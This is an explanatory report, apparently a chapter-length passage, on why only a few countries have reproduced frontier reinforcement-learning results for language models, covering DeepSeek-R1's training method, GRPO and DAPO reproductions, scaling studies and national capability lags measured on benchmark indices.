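# Why Only a Few Countries Reproduce Frontier Reinforcement Learning Results

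## What a frontier reinforcement learning result is and what counts as reproducing it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Since 2024 the method has become central to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and agents, which carry out tasks by operating software.

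OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability. It described the training algorithm, the main settings and the order of the training stages in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and put the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) online for anyone to download.

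Nearly two years on, few countries have a comparable model of their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 50 of 2025's notable models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and no more than one to any other place on its chart. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the judgement that no middle power (an influential state that is not a superpower) can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) divides the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the others, to varying degrees.

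Anyone can read the method, but it has produced strong models in very few places. How odd this is depends on what counts as reproducing the result, which depends on what the result consists of.

### How developers make a reasoning model

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. According to Stanford HAI, the leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. All later training is called post-training, and it has two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example questions. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a score for what it produces instead of an example to imitate.

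DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without fine-tuning it first. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was strong at mathematics, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and then had the model generate candidate answers. It used the best of these, along with other material, for another round of fine-tuning. This round used about 800,000 examples in all, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last stage of reinforcement learning added scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

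Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported scores by training stage in the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, so the extra stages added about two points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests, they raised the score from 24.7% to 87.6%. A team that copies only the reinforcement learning on the base model can therefore reproduce the striking mathematics score and still lack a usable product.

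The reinforcement learning was also the cheaper part of training. In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning phase, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training a single model. Epoch AI expected laboratories to scale up the reinforcement learning phase by orders of magnitude.

### One step of reinforcement learning

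Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77.

In DeepSeek's set-up, the model writes 16 separate answers to each question. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose four of them list the eight primes and get 77, while the others count 1 as a prime and get 78, or leave out 2 and get 75. A grader, here a few lines of code, compares the final number in each rollout with 77 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The average reward for the group is 4/16, or 0.25, so a correct rollout is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, rescales those differences and uses them to change the model's parameters, making the tokens in the correct rollouts slightly more probable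 and those in the wrong ones slightly less.

The reward depends on the final answer and, in DeepSeek's case, on whether the model laid out its reasoning in the required format. Nobody marks the line where an attempt went wrong. Each training step for R1-Zero covered 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and that limit doubled late in the run. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

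If all 16 rollouts are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never produces a correct answer, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for that model. This may be why, as Lambert reports, reasoning training seems to have become viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. Guo and colleagues name hard questions, a reliable grader (they say "verifier") and enough computing power as the key to their own result.

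Training an agent follows the same loop but requires more components. Each task comes with an environment, which consists of the software the model acts in (such as a folder of code and a command line) and the grader. A rollout becomes a series of commands and their results, and the grader might run a set of tests on the program the model produces. R1 had no such training and could not use a search engine or a calculator, though Guo and colleagues thought a suitable environment would not be hard to build and expected the next version to fix the problem. Lambert's table of technical reports from 2025 lists training on agent tasks for later Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, so anyone trying to catch up at the end of that year had more to reproduce than in January.

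### Three strengths of reproduction

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes replicability as a different team getting qualitatively similar results with its own code and possibly its own data. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) distinguishes reproducing an outcome, which requires the same or nearly the same numbers, from reproducing an interpretation, which requires only that the conclusion hold. Both papers define reproduction against a fixed result. The best AI models keep improving, however, so a comparison between countries needs three levels of reproduction: showing the effect on a small model, matching the published score, and matching the frontier, meaning the capability of the best models released anywhere by a given date.

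Showing the effect is cheap. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $30 training a small model called TinyZero on the number puzzle from the game show *Countdown*, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, overstated the finding. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, had claimed to reproduce R1-Zero only in that game.

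Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, spent $42 training a model with 1.5 billion parameters and raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 46.7%, just above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. The comparison with o1-preview is somewhat doubtful because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the margin is less than one problem, and two other models from the same project scored 30.0%. The improvement on a second competition, from 63% to as much as 80%, is better evidence that the training had an effect.

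Matching the published score is harder, and a team can do it without being independent. Judging its independence also requires knowing which model it started from. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview at 79.7% on AIME 2024, a tenth of a point below R1, with a small fraction of R1's parameters. But its developers started from a model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, that is, by training a smaller model on R1's outputs. That starting model already scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on the same base model, without distillation, the model reached only 47.0%. Training on R1's outputs therefore accounts for most of the difference between that score and R1's.

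The frontier keeps moving. R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A team that trained an exact equal of R1 today would have fully reproduced a published result but would still be far behind the frontier, which now includes models such as Anthropic's Mythos. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the US government temporarily cut off all foreign access to Mythos in 2026.

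Singapore has clearly shown the effect but has not matched the frontier. Liu and colleagues, who work at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 27 hours on eight A100 chips, or 216 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 16.7% with the same prompt format before training. This was the best result then known for a model of that size trained in this way. The team also understood the published method well enough to find and correct a flaw in GRPO that made wrong answers grow longer during training. Singapore also leads the world, with Switzerland, in AI researchers and developers per head. But 43.3% is little more than half of R1-Zero's score, the base model came from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore has no frontier model.

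### Laboratories and countries

Saying that "Singapore" reproduced a result is a simplification, because laboratories train frontier models and states mostly do not. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of what they do well and badly are found primarily inside those laboratories. Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted by sector for 2025. OpenAI released 19 of them, nearly four times South Korea's total of five, and four of those five came from one firm, LG AI Research. With national totals this small, one company's change of plan can look like a change in a country's ability.

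The totals also depend on the counting rules. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper works at an institution there, so an international project counts once for each country involved. Its separate tally by organisation lists DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under Google.

Dang and Ngo work in Vietnam and Singapore, but they started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which DeepSeek had built on a model from Alibaba. They also adapted training code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI software. If results are assigned by author affiliation, theirs goes to Vietnam and Singapore, and China gets no credit for the model that made a $42 run possible.

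The country is still hard to do without as a unit of analysis, because governments act at that level. The order that cut off foreign access to Mythos, for example, applied by nationality, regardless of how skilled the excluded laboratories were. It therefore makes sense to keep the country as the unit and to ask, for each result, which laboratory ran the training and what it took from elsewhere.

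### The candidate explanations

Six explanations could account for the short list of countries. They are compatible, and each may matter more for some countries or levels of capability than for others.

- Published papers leave out settings, data filtering and engineering choices without which a training run fails or falls short.
- Pre-training a large model and then generating millions of long rollouts with it takes more computing power than laboratories in most countries can buy or rent.
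- Leading developers hold training tasks and graders that others lack, and some developers also gain by training on the outputs of stronger models.
- Large training runs depend on experienced teams with tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and do not write down, and on organisations with the absorptive capacity to take in and use what others have discovered.
- Other countries are on the same path and will reach today's frontier level after a lag, by which time the frontier may have moved again.
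- Some governments and companies could try to compete but prefer to put their money into using AI, or into other parts of its supply chain.

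## Which countries have reproduced frontier results, and how long it took

The record of frontier reinforcement learning results starts on 12 September 2024, with the release of o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini.

### The first reasoning model from each country

The table below gives the first reasoning model that a developer in each country trained with reinforcement learning and released for general use. It leaves out small research demonstrations such as those from Singapore and Vietnam.

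| Country | Model | Developer | Base model | Released | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | o1-preview | OpenAI | Not disclosed | September 2024 | 0 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (own) | January 2025 | 4 |
| South Korea | EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | EXAONE 3.5 (own) | March 2025 | 6 |
| India | Sarvam-M | Sarvam AI | Mistral Small (French) | May 2025 | 8 |
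| France | Magistral | Mistral AI | Mistral Small and Medium (own) | June 2025 | 9 |
| Canada | Command A Reasoning | Cohere | Command A (own) | August 2025 | 11 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think | MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and the company G42 | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) | September 2025 | 12 |
| India, on its own base | Sarvam 30B and 105B | Sarvam AI | Own | March 2026 | 18 |
| Japan | No clear first model | | | | |

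Epoch AI dates R1 to 20 January 2025 and Magistral to 10 June 2025. Artificial Analysis, in *Sarvam 30B (High)*, dates Sarvam 30B to 6 March 2026. The other dates come from the developers' announcements.

Several entries would change under a slightly different rule. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 in November 2024, two months after o1-preview. South Korea's date would slip to July 2025 if the rule required outside recognition. That month Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed the startup Upstage's Solar Pro 2 as a frontier model, the first from Korea according to The Asia Business Daily's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis... First in Korea*. Japan has no date because companies such as CyberAgent and ELYZA released reasoning models in 2025 that adapted Chinese ones, largely by fine-tuning. Whether these models count depends on how much reinforcement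 learning and how much Japanese work the rule requires.

All seven countries with a date in the table had a model within a year of o1-preview. The table omits countries that tried and failed. Still, that speed suggests that getting the method to work at all was not the main obstacle for these seven.

Release order is a poor guide to a model's strength. Sarvam-M came out about three weeks before Magistral, yet it scores only 8 on Artificial Analysis' main index, compared with 57 for the leading American model in spring 2026. Sarvam had also started from a French model. India took ten more months to release reasoning models it had pre-trained itself, and the larger of them scored 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026).

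Releasing a reasoning model is also easier than matching o1, even for China. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, R1 scores about 139 and the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scores about 143. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking clearly passed that level in July 2025, with a score of 145. China therefore took four months to follow the preview of o1 with a reasoning model of its own and, by this measure, perhaps seven months from the full version's release to surpass it.

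### Where each country stands

Artificial Analysis combines results from a set of benchmarks into a single score, the Intelligence Index. The company often revises the set, which can change an unchanged model's score by several points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4 in late May 2026, according to the news site AIScroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*. The same model scored 56 after Artificial Analysis (2026) moved in June to version 4.1, which uses harder agent tasks and gives them more weight. The scores below can therefore be compared within a row, but between rows only if the version is the same.

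| 2026 | Index version | US | China | South Korea | France | Canada | UAE | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Intelligence Index, before 4.1 | 57 | 50 | 32 | 27 | – | 24 | 18 |
| Late May | Intelligence Index, before 4.1 | 61 | – | – | 39 | 37 | – | – |
| July | Intelligence Index 4.1 | 60 | 57 | – | – | – | – | – |
| August | Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | 63 | – | 47 | – | – | – | – |
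| December | Progress Index 1 | 368 | 337 (open-weight) | – | – | – | – | – |

The spring row comes from a ranking of countries by their best model. Artificial Analysis' own page on the Sarvam models confirms two of its figures, 18 for Sarvam 105B and 27 for the French model Mistral Small 4. One release can change such a ranking. By late May, Mistral Medium 3.5 had raised France's score to 39, and Cohere's Command A+ had a score of 37 for Canada.

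China came closest to the top on 16 July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 with a score of 57. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. It held third place for eight days, until Claude Opus 5 entered at 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). At that point, six laboratories had models scoring above 50, four of them American and two Chinese.

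South Korea leads the rest. In August Artificial Analysis called it a "solid" third, and Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) lists four Korean models with scores of 30 or more. Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, scored 47, and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42. No model from outside the United States and China scored higher than these two, so the best French, Canadian, Emirati and Indian models stood at 42 or less. Claude Opus 5 led the same version at 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Money Today reads Korea's third place as a sign of how many competitive developers the country has, and the 16-point gap to the leader supports that reading. (Motif 3 came out of a government-backed competition, which a later section examines.)

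The most useful figures for December are on a separate scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 on 3 December and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, at 337. China's best closed model could score higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

None of these indices isolates reinforcement learning. They score finished products, and a low score does not show which stage of training fell short.

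### How far behind, in months

One can convert a score gap into a time lag by finding the first date on which a leading model reached the follower's score and counting the time since. Raschka does this for open-weight models on the day their parameters became public. R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time from o1-preview to R1. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

A model's lag is smallest at release and grows by one day each day after that. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December. A fair average lag has to include the time between releases.

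For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To test for significance, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled data and treated the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months.

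The estimated lag depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the statistics. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Closed models completed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and since that length doubles every five and a half months for closed models, Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private.

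The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar split within a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI uses a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. CAISI fits these values to thousands of results, which places every model on one scale even if some tests are much harder than others. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

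CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, which is a reason for caution. But it chose its tests without regard to the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Its figure also agrees with the longer lag on private benchmarks. For tests that developers could not easily prepare for, eight months is a better estimate of the lag in spring 2026 than four.

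### Open-weight lag and national lag

Most of these figures measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which can differ a good deal from how far Chinese models trail American ones. People often confuse the two gaps because the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. Over nearly the same period, it found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

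Part of the difference comes from American companies that publish their parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it appeared in 2024, and for a while it was the leading open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind, about three months further than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading American laboratories sell access to their best models but don't publish the parameters, so this gap doesn't mean that the United States trails China by three months.

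Followers also withhold model weights. Mistral offered Medium 3 only as a paid service, so a study restricted to open-weight models would miss it and understate France's progress. The choice of release date can also distort the measured lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but published the parameters 12 days later. Its lag was 52 days measured to the initial release and 64 days measured to the publication of the parameters.

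An open-weight lag measures how long the rest of the world waits to download a model with a given capability. That wait matters to a government in Warsaw or Nairobi, but it has little to do with whether anyone there could have trained the model.

None of these studies gives a lag for a third country, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate for France. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, a level o1-mini had passed in September 2024, so France was about eight months behind. This estimate is very uncertain because Medium 3's score could plausibly be anywhere from 125 to 136, and a score in the lower part of that range would make the lag much longer. Medium 3 was also not a reasoning model. A comparable estimate for South Korea or India would need older models' scores on the current version of an index.

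### Problems in assigning models to countries

The United Kingdom does not appear in either table, although Google DeepMind is based there. Epoch AI classifies the laboratory's models inconsistently, under both the United States and the United Kingdom in one dataset and under the United States alone in another. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, had the highest ECI score in the data to the end of that year. The United Kingdom would be at the frontier and ahead of China if the model were credited to it, but would have nothing comparable if the model were credited to the United States.

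Britain is best treated as a partial case. Researchers in London clearly have the skills, but an American parent company owns the results and pays for the computing power.

When a team borrows its base model, its results show that it can carry out reinforcement learning, but not whether it could have produced the base. The Emirati developers of K2 Think ran their own reinforcement learning on a model that Alibaba had pre-trained in China. Sarvam-M likewise adds reinforcement learning to a base pre-trained in France. American companies also borrow base models. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on one from the Chinese company Z.ai, and INTELLECT-3 scored 22 on the Intelligence Index, one point below Z.ai's own GLM-4.5-Air.

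There is no agreed limit on how much borrowing is acceptable. South Korea's government had to set one for its competition, and it excluded the internet company Naver for using encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to SemiAnalysis. Encoders convert images or sound into a form a language model can process. Under a rule that strict, the UAE's date in the first table would disappear and India's would move to March 2026.

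Unreleased models mostly make the followers' lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka makes the same caveat about his lags. If an American laboratory reaches a score in March and releases the model in June, a Chinese laboratory that matches it in September appears three months behind but is really six months behind. Followers can also hold models back, but they have less reason to, since a strong release attracts customers and, in Korea's case, public money. In May 2026, Upstage's chief executive announced that an unfinished Solar model had passed 40 points, before anyone outside the company could use it.

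The remaining problem is that reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores quickly without improving a model much elsewhere. It works best where answers are easy to check, and many well-known benchmarks consist of such questions, so a developer with limited resources can gain points by training on similar problems. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 fit this pattern. The model scored between 96% and 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

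Narrow training could explain the gap, but so could a weaker base model or less practice with agent environments, because PortBench tasks are long. Tasks described as "agentic" can also be very different. Sarvam 105B scored slightly higher than GLM-4.5-Air on Artificial Analysis' combined agent score, 25 to 21, but on a hard command-line test it completed 1.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. A country can therefore be close to the frontier in competition mathematics and far from it in software work, and a single national score does not show the difference.

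## What the published methods leave out

If gaps in published papers keep most countries away from the frontier, a capable team that follows the DeepSeek-R1 paper should fall short of DeepSeek's scores, then catch up once it has what the paper left out. Several teams have effectively tested this. Their results are easier to follow with an understanding of the algorithm.

### GRPO step by step

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, where "policy" means the model being trained. DeepSeek designed it to use less compute than PPO, the older standard algorithm, which trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares each answer with the rest of its group.

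Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so that two rewards are 1 and six are 0. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage a:

a = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero. A correct answer has a larger advantage when fewer answers are correct. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65.

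The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to increase this quantity:

J = average over the group of min[ρ × a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × a] − β × D

Here ρ is the probability of an answer under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. It starts at 1. Raising ρ for correct answers and lowering it for wrong ones increases J. The clip function limits this increase. With ε = 0.2, J stops rising once a correct answer is 20% more probable, so a few lucky answers cannot change the model too much in one step. The last term, D, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for this. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 and updated the reference copy every 400 steps.

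Even this formula leaves choices open. *DeepSeek-R1* prints it with a single ρ that compares the probabilities of whole answers. Other teams' papers write GRPO with a separate ρ for every token and average first within each answer, then across answers. With that averaging, a token in a 10,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token one. Liu and colleagues in Singapore corrected this flaw.

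A single setting can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. When DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse with one parameter at 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to GRPO with that parameter at 1.0.

### What DeepSeek released

The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, from January 2025, contained the algorithm, the reward rules, the prompt template and the order of the training stages, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). It also described two approaches that had failed. That spring, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reported that the material DeepSeek had not released included the training data and the configurations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

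A later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* supplied many of the settings, including learning rates, batch sizes and length limits. It also gave the number of reinforcement learning questions of each type: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. But it did not include the questions. The sentence announcing the data's release has "xxx" in place of a web address, although DeepSeek attached the data for the paper's reviewers. The code it lists is for running the finished models, not for training them.

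A description of a dataset is a poor substitute for the data because small filtering choices have large effects. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that Bespoke Labs, one of the groups that tried to recreate R1's fine-tuning data, kept 25% of its examples when it used fixed rules to discard solutions with wrong answers, and 73% after it switched to a language model as the judge. The rules had presumably rejected many correct answers because of how those answers were written.

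DeepSeek had a similar problem with contest programming questions, whose official tests are not public. It had an older model write programs that generate tests, threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that exposed known wrong solutions. Another team can repeat this work from the description but cannot compare its tests with DeepSeek's.

### ByteDance's attempt to match DeepSeek

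*DAPO* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance with Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is the clearest test of the missing-details explanation. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, the Alibaba base model that DeepSeek had trained to 47% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning. ByteDance's first run with plain GRPO scored 30%.

The team then added the following changes one after another.

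| Change | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | Sound reasoning received a penalty for being long | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit to 0.28 | Answers to the same question became nearly identical | 38% |
| Phase in a penalty as answers approach the limit | A sudden penalty makes the reward noisy | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers counted for less | 42% |
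| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | Such questions teach the model nothing | 50% |

The paper counts the two length-related changes as one technique, for a total of four. The final model beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps.

The clipping change shows how a setting that looks minor can limit a training run. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The model therefore becomes more certain of what it already does and tries fewer of the alternatives that reinforcement learning depends on.

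ByteDance also had to rewrite its maths problems so that every answer is a whole number, because a simple grader may not detect that two differently written expressions are equal. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new answer was a + b + c. The team published the resulting 17,000 questions along with its training code.

The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that ByteDance's changes only partly match what DeepSeek had left out. Both teams generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches. DeepSeek allowed longer answers (32,768 tokens against 20,480), used a learning rate twice as high, kept the penalty for drifting that ByteDance dropped, and trained on code and science as well as mathematics. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which is 50 times the usual value and would let the token at 0.01 rise to 0.11. The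 paper calls the clip ratio crucial but gives no value for the run on Qwen2.5-32B, which ByteDance was trying to match. ByteDance's change to clipping, which it named Clip-Higher, may have been a partial rediscovery of DeepSeek's setting. Some of its other changes may be a different way of reaching the same score.

Either way, a strong team that had read the paper and used the same base model started 17 points short. It closed the gap and published its solution within eight weeks of R1's release.

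### Other reproductions and the problem of measurement

Many groups avoided the need for the missing details by training on R1's answers. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. Light-R1 used the same approach with about 79,000 examples and scored 73.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* makes clear that these projects reproduced DeepSeek's distilled models, so they do not test whether DeepSeek's paper was enough to build R1.

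Careless evaluation can also make a reproduction look better than it is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) is about this problem. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, its score on a single attempt at the test has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. ByteDance repeated the test 32 times for each model, which reduces the standard deviation of the average score to less than 2 points. But two training runs with identical settings can also produce models with different scores, so the individual gains of one or two points in ByteDance's table could be due to chance, although the total gain of 20 points is too large for that.

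Test questions can also leak into training data. Light-R1's developers found that several open datasets, including Open-R1's, contained questions from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. Of the fine-tuning projects that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reviews, only two explicitly reported a proper check for such overlaps.

### When a missing detail lowers the ceiling

ByteDance's experiments leave open whether a team with an inferior recipe could catch up by training for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this kind of question, largely at Meta. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varied one part of the recipe at a time, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped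 curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches as training continues. M is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs, which reflects the recipe's efficiency. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

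One of the changes that raised the ceiling most was a fix for rounding errors. In this set-up, one group of chips generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and the two run different software. Because of rounding, they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO depends on the ratio ρ between those probabilities, so small errors disturb the learning signal. The Chinese company MiniMax had found that the errors were worst in the model's last layer and fixed them by using 32-bit numbers there. When Khatri and colleagues adopted the fix, the ceiling A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Three runs with identical settings suggested a margin of error of about 0.02.

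To illustrate the consequence, suppose the formula's remaining values are a starting success rate of 0.25 for both versions, B = 1, and M = 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Without the fix (A = 0.52) | With the fix (A = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.385 | 0.430 |
| 15,000 | 0.453 | 0.520 |
| 100,000 | 0.507 | 0.593 |

At 15,000 GPU-hours, the version with the fix has made three quarters of its total gain and reached 0.52 (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.36). The version without the fix has a ceiling of 0.52, which it would approach but never reach, however long it trained. Under these assumptions, more compute on the same run cannot make up for the missing detail.

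In practice, an inferior recipe may become unstable before it nears its ceiling. The study's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. A version modelled on DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000. (That version used ε = 0.2, whereas DeepSeek reports 10 for R1, so it may not show how DeepSeek's own recipe would behave.) A team that can run only short experiments would never see these failures, and could choose a recipe that does well early and breaks down later.

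Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a final recipe, ScaleRL, and then removed them one at a time. The ceiling hardly moved, even without the rounding fix, though most removals made training less efficient. The fix therefore matters a lot in some recipes and very little in others. It helped again when the team trained a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

The ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of training questions. Scout, the larger model, had a ceiling of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the smaller one, and passed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computing. Longer answers and larger batches each raised the smaller model's ceiling to about 0.645. A laboratory with enough computing power can therefore make up for an imperfect recipe by training a bigger model, which a poorer laboratory cannot do.

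Readers can't easily guess from a paper which details will matter. Dividing by the standard deviation is a prominent part of the GRPO formula, but Khatri and colleagues got similar results with and without it. A reader would not suspect from the formula that the rounding in the last layer matters.

### Dependence on the base model

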